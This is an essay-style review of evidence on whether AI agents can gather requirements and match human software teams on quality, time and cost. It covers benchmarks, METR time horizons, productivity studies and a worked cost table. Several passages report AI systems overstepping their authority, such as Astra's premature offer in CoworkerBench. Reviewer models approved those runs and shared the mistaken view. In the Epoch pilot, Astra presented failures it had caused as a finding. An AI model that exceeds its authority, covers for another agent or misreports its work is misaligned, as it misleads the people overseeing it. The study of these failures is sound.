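Agents can already write good requirements for a program that exists. For ICAE-Bench, an agent drafted each requirements document from a program's code and tests. Peng and colleagues then had Opus 4.8 build the program from the document, and corrected the document or the tests wherever a failure revealed a mistake. The specifications in TestSuiteBench came from a similar process. In both cases, checking the original program could settle any doubt about what the document should say.

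For a new product, the agent has to interview people instead, and it will probably miss some requirements. Even the most thorough questioner in ICAE-Bench's main test missed about a quarter of the hidden requirements. An agent that then wrote a specification would have to leave the missing ones open or guess them.

The guesses are the greater danger because they look just like requirements once they are in the document. If a restaurant's owner asks for a bill splitter, the agent's draft might include the sentence "Parties of eight or more pay a 10 percent service charge". The owner may have said this, or the agent may have assumed it because many restaurants do it. An owner who only skims the draft could approve the charge without noticing it. Marking each line as stated, inferred or still open would make the draft less tidy, but the owner could check the inferred lines first. *SWE-Clar*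 (2026), a study of whether coding agents can clarify clients' incomplete requirements, makes a similar distinction in its analysis of conversations between clients and freelancers. It leaves out any freelancer's proposal that the client never confirmed.

### Whether this is the next skill that models will learn

Some people expect models to learn requirements work over the next few generations, as they learned coding. The best support for this view is the large gap between current models. *ORGWorld* (Wong et al., 2026) has agents work full nine-hour days in simulated companies, where they must infer their obligations and get colleagues to do parts of a shared project. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6 percent of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models tested solved fewer than 20 percent. The best models would probably not be so far ahead if the work depended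 on something that models fundamentally lack.

In CoworkerBench, too, a model's success rate correlates strongly with its general capability (0.93 across nine models). Several failures in SWE-CoWork also look easy to fix. For example, a harness could track unanswered questions and prevent the agent from finishing until it has followed up on each one.

The opposing view is that requirements depend on local knowledge, values and authority, which a model doesn't have. Local knowledge is the weakest of these three objections, because an agent can learn much of it by asking, as a new employee would. The objection still holds for facts that nobody thinks to mention, such as another department's reliance on an odd output.

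Requirements that depend on values are harder to work out. Whether the restaurant should charge large parties extra depends on how its owner weighs income against goodwill, and no document contains the right answer. A model could learn to predict the owner's choice and might usually be right. But the late requirements suggest that people sometimes don't know what they want until they see it, and in those cases there is no settled preference to predict.

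However well an agent understands the business, it can't approve a new charge unless someone has given it the authority to do so. Companies delegate such authority to employees and could delegate it to agents. Whether they should depends on whether agents stay within their limits, and so far they often don't. In CoworkerBench, models passed 92.8 percent of the checks that were only technically difficult, but 74.9 percent of those on respecting other people's authority and responsibilities. The three strongest configurations passed 86.0 percent of the checks on authority, so this seems to be improving.

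A related ability, keeping confidences, may not improve in the same way. Its correlation with a model's general capability was only 0.30, compared with 0.87 for all the other checks. This result rests on just 36 checks, so it is far from certain. It matters for requirements work because colleagues often tell an interviewer things in confidence, such as a planned price rise or a dispute with a supplier.

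A second agent might not notice when the first has exceeded its authority. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without showing them the list of checks. Four of the five objected to fewer than half of the failed runs. They approved both runs in which Astra had made the premature offer, and shared its mistaken idea of who was in charge. In one of these reviews, Fable 5.2 wrote that the slot was "hers to schedule".

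A company that wants agents to fill gaps in a specification therefore has to tell them which gaps they may fill. The restaurant's owner could let an agent decide the screen layout but require it to ask about anything that changes what a customer pays. This short rule is another requirement that a person has to write.

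## Do agents match human teams, and at what cost?

Human teams also misread requirements and ship bugs, so a company choosing between engineers and agents needs to know which would do better on the same job. The third version of the claim is that agents match a team in quality, time and cost once the requirements, specifications and tests are good enough. This version has the least evidence of the three because very few researchers have given people and agents the same software to build and measured both.

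### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a company wants to compare five engineers with a group of agents on a new payments service. The result would be informative only under these conditions:

- Both sides start with the same specification and tests, and can ask the same questions.
- The engineers actually build the service, and somebody records their hours.
- The same hidden tests, simulated attacks and reviewers judge both versions, and the reviewers don't know who wrote which.
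- Each side's bill includes the time people spend on writing the specification and tests, supervising the work and repairing the result.

Most published comparisons don't meet the second condition. Epoch AI's figure of 2 to 17 weeks for gotree and Toub's figure for GitHub's rewrite are both estimates. Every did measure people, but only two engineers on one program.

Measured human baselines are scarce because they are expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. A team baseline takes far more time per attempt, about 2,600 hours for five people working for three months.

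Engineers who will work without AI are also getting harder to find. METR used to run a randomised trial that compared developers' speed with and without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls that method unreliable now, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Many also ran several agents at once, which makes time per task harder to measure. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested.

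METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a newer pilot study, comes closer to a fair test. It gave people eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the other group did in eight. Everyone had AI help, so the pilot compares two models, not agents with people. Adding a group of engineers without AI and a group of agents without engineers would make it a direct test of the claim.

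### Agents against skilled individuals

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure that compares agents with people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. They timed experts on a set of tasks and had models attempt the same ones. Their method then fits a curve in which a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

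1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *h* is the horizon, and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

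That is strong evidence that agents can match an individual expert on a well-defined task, but a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length. If *k* were 1, to take an illustrative value, the same model would succeed on 80 percent of tasks that take about 7 hours and 90 percent of tasks that take 3 hours.

Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

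The 27-hour figure is inexact because METR often had to estimate how long the longest tasks would take humans. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in March that this was one reason the estimates for recent models were noisy. For example, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals usually differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The reanalysis also found a bias against the models,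 because METR averages only people's successful attempts. Accounting for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

Equal multiples of task length don't always represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

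Even if agents could reliably complete 27-hour tasks, that would be only about three and a half days of one person's work, far less than a team project. Agents have completed much larger jobs, such as Bun's port, but they had a million checks to guide them and Sumner watching. The horizon is an average over many tasks, so it doesn't limit what agents can do in such favourable conditions.

### Results on companies' own work

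The tasks agents can complete are much shorter when the work comes from a company's daily business. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs down to 25 percent for writing the software that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the lower rate as stumbling on core software engineering. Writing that software is much closer to production work than monitoring training runs is.

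These human times are estimates too. According to an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

Agents therefore succeed about half the time on METR tasks that take 27 hours and on OpenAI tasks that take roughly three. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) similarly compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. For the same models, the lengths implied by METR's trend are 33 times those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those on Google's. Naam concludes that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and overstate what agents can do in messy real work. The exact ratios are uncertain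 because Naam inferred the METR figures from another index of model ability. One objection to the comparison is that some of the companies' tasks were impossible.

Part of this gap comes from missing specifications. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, whereas a researcher's request may depend on unfamiliar internal systems or on what the researcher has in mind. Better documents might not close most of the gap, though, because in SWE-CoWork the two models that received complete requirements passed more tests but finished no more assignments.

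In November, Epoch AI tested whether models could replace its own staff by giving Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

Only part of that work is software. The October round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, for example, Astra set an output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures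 as an important finding about the models it was testing.

The result is therefore better evidence about judgment than about building software from a specification. Tasks can also quickly become too easy for the test. Epoch AI removed one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and now partly automates that work.

### Whether whole teams deliver faster

Agents could speed up every engineer on a team without the team delivering much sooner. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that sells business software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in April 2026, by which time it labelled about 90 percent of changes as AI-written.

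AI probably didn't cause all of the doubling. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated that adopting AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The changes also became larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But output in the company's older code increased almost not at all.

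Reviewing became the bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and people increasingly approved them without comment. The company didn't have to reverse or repair merged changes more often than before, which suggests that quality didn't decline, at least for faults that appear quickly. He and colleagues consider the gain closer to an upper bound than to an average, because the company paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged their use. But the study covers models only up to Opus 4.6, and models have improved a great deal since.

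Merged changes are also an incomplete measure of how much new software reaches users. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. With the most autonomous tools, the number of recorded changes rose by 180 percent, but projects rose by 50 percent and releases by only 30 percent. Each release therefore contained more than twice as many changes as before, some of which may have been useful improvements.

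One explanation is that most of the work in software development isn't coding. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at 25 to 35 percent of the work, and the rest is review, understanding requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation. By the formula used earlier for Brooks's argument, removing all of the coding and testing would make a project only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Agents can exceed that limit only by also doing some of the other work, and they increasingly do review and debugging.

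AI companies may be getting more out of agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. This result covers a whole organisation, but it measures progress in AI research rather than software delivery, and the agents worked alongside many engineers. Outsiders also can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

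### A worked cost comparison

Suppose a company needs a program about the size of gotree. The working hours below are assumptions. An engineer costs $100 an hour and would take eight 40-hour weeks to write the program and its tests, which is within Epoch AI's range. One attempt by an agent costs $250, close to the price of the gotree run, and the company pays for four attempts. The agents need a more exact specification and a separate test suite, and people have to supervise them and check the finished code more carefully.

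| Work | Engineers without agents | Agents with human support |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 40 hours, $4,000 | 80 hours, $8,000 |
| Separate test suite | Included in the coding | 80 hours, $8,000 |
| Coding | 320 hours, $32,000 | $1,000 of tokens |
| Supervision | Included in the coding | 20 hours, $2,000 |
| Final review and repairs | 40 hours, $4,000 | 60 hours, $6,000 |
| Total | 400 hours, $40,000 | 240 hours, $25,000 |

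With these numbers, agents save 38 percent. Tokens are only 4 percent of the agents' bill, so cheaper models would hardly change the result. Other assumptions matter far more:

- If the exact specification and the tests already exist, the engineers cost $36,000 and the agents $9,000.
- If preparing the specification and tests for the agents takes 310 hours instead of 160, both sides cost $40,000.
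- If the engineers need only two weeks to write the program, they cost $16,000 and the agents still cost $25,000. If they need 17 weeks, they cost $76,000.

The answer could therefore reverse depending on how long people would take, which is uncertain. The table also leaves out maintenance, which could favour either side. Tangled code would make later changes more expensive, but the company could reuse the precise specification and the tests for years.

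Tokens make up a larger share of the total cost when agents run all day or work on a large project. GitHub's rewrite used about $120,000 of tokens, while Toub's three weeks would cost $12,000 at the example's rate of $800 a day for an engineer, not counting the teammates who reviewed the work. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, three times the engineer's daily rate and up from just over $600 in mid-August. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

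Failed attempts add to the cost as well. Suppose a task takes an engineer three hours, or $300. An agent's attempt costs $20 in tokens and half an hour of an engineer's time to check, so $70 in all, and the engineer does the task if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost is 70 + 300(1 − *p*) dollars:

- At 79 percent, OpenAI's rate for monitoring training runs, it is $133.
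- At 46 percent, it is $232.
- At 25 percent, the rate for serving code, it is $295, hardly less than the engineer alone.

This assumes that the engineer can spot every failure in half an hour. If the engineer misses any, the agent's cost also includes the damage those failures cause later.

### What agents and teams each do better

Agents already work far faster than human teams. About 64 agents worked at once on Bun's 11-day port, and a company could hardly hire and brief 64 engineers for such a short job. Translating a program into another programming language suits agents especially well, because they can check their work against the old program and divide the work by file.

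Working in parallel helps less when the parts depend on one another, as with the Linux kernel in Carlini's project. A group of agents therefore gets less done than its size would suggest, but human teams have similar trouble coordinating, so this doesn't put agents at a disadvantage to them.

Agents are also taking over some of the help colleagues used to give one another. OpenAI says in its September report that attendance has fallen at several of the sessions where its teams helped researchers troubleshoot experiments, and that one team has stopped holding its sessions.

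A team still does more than agents when the work requires judgment about what to build or knowledge that nobody has written down. Old systems often depend on such knowledge, which may be why He and colleagues found so little gain in older code. A team also keeps a product running after its release, answers to customers when it fails and decides which complaints deserve a change. The experiments on whole programs end when the code is finished, so they don't test whether agents would do this work well for several years.

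At the company that He and colleagues studied, engineers at every level of seniority got much more done with AI, and few employers will now pay a team to work without it. Agents working alone would therefore have to match a team that uses the same agents, which they can do only on jobs where the people don't add enough to justify their cost.
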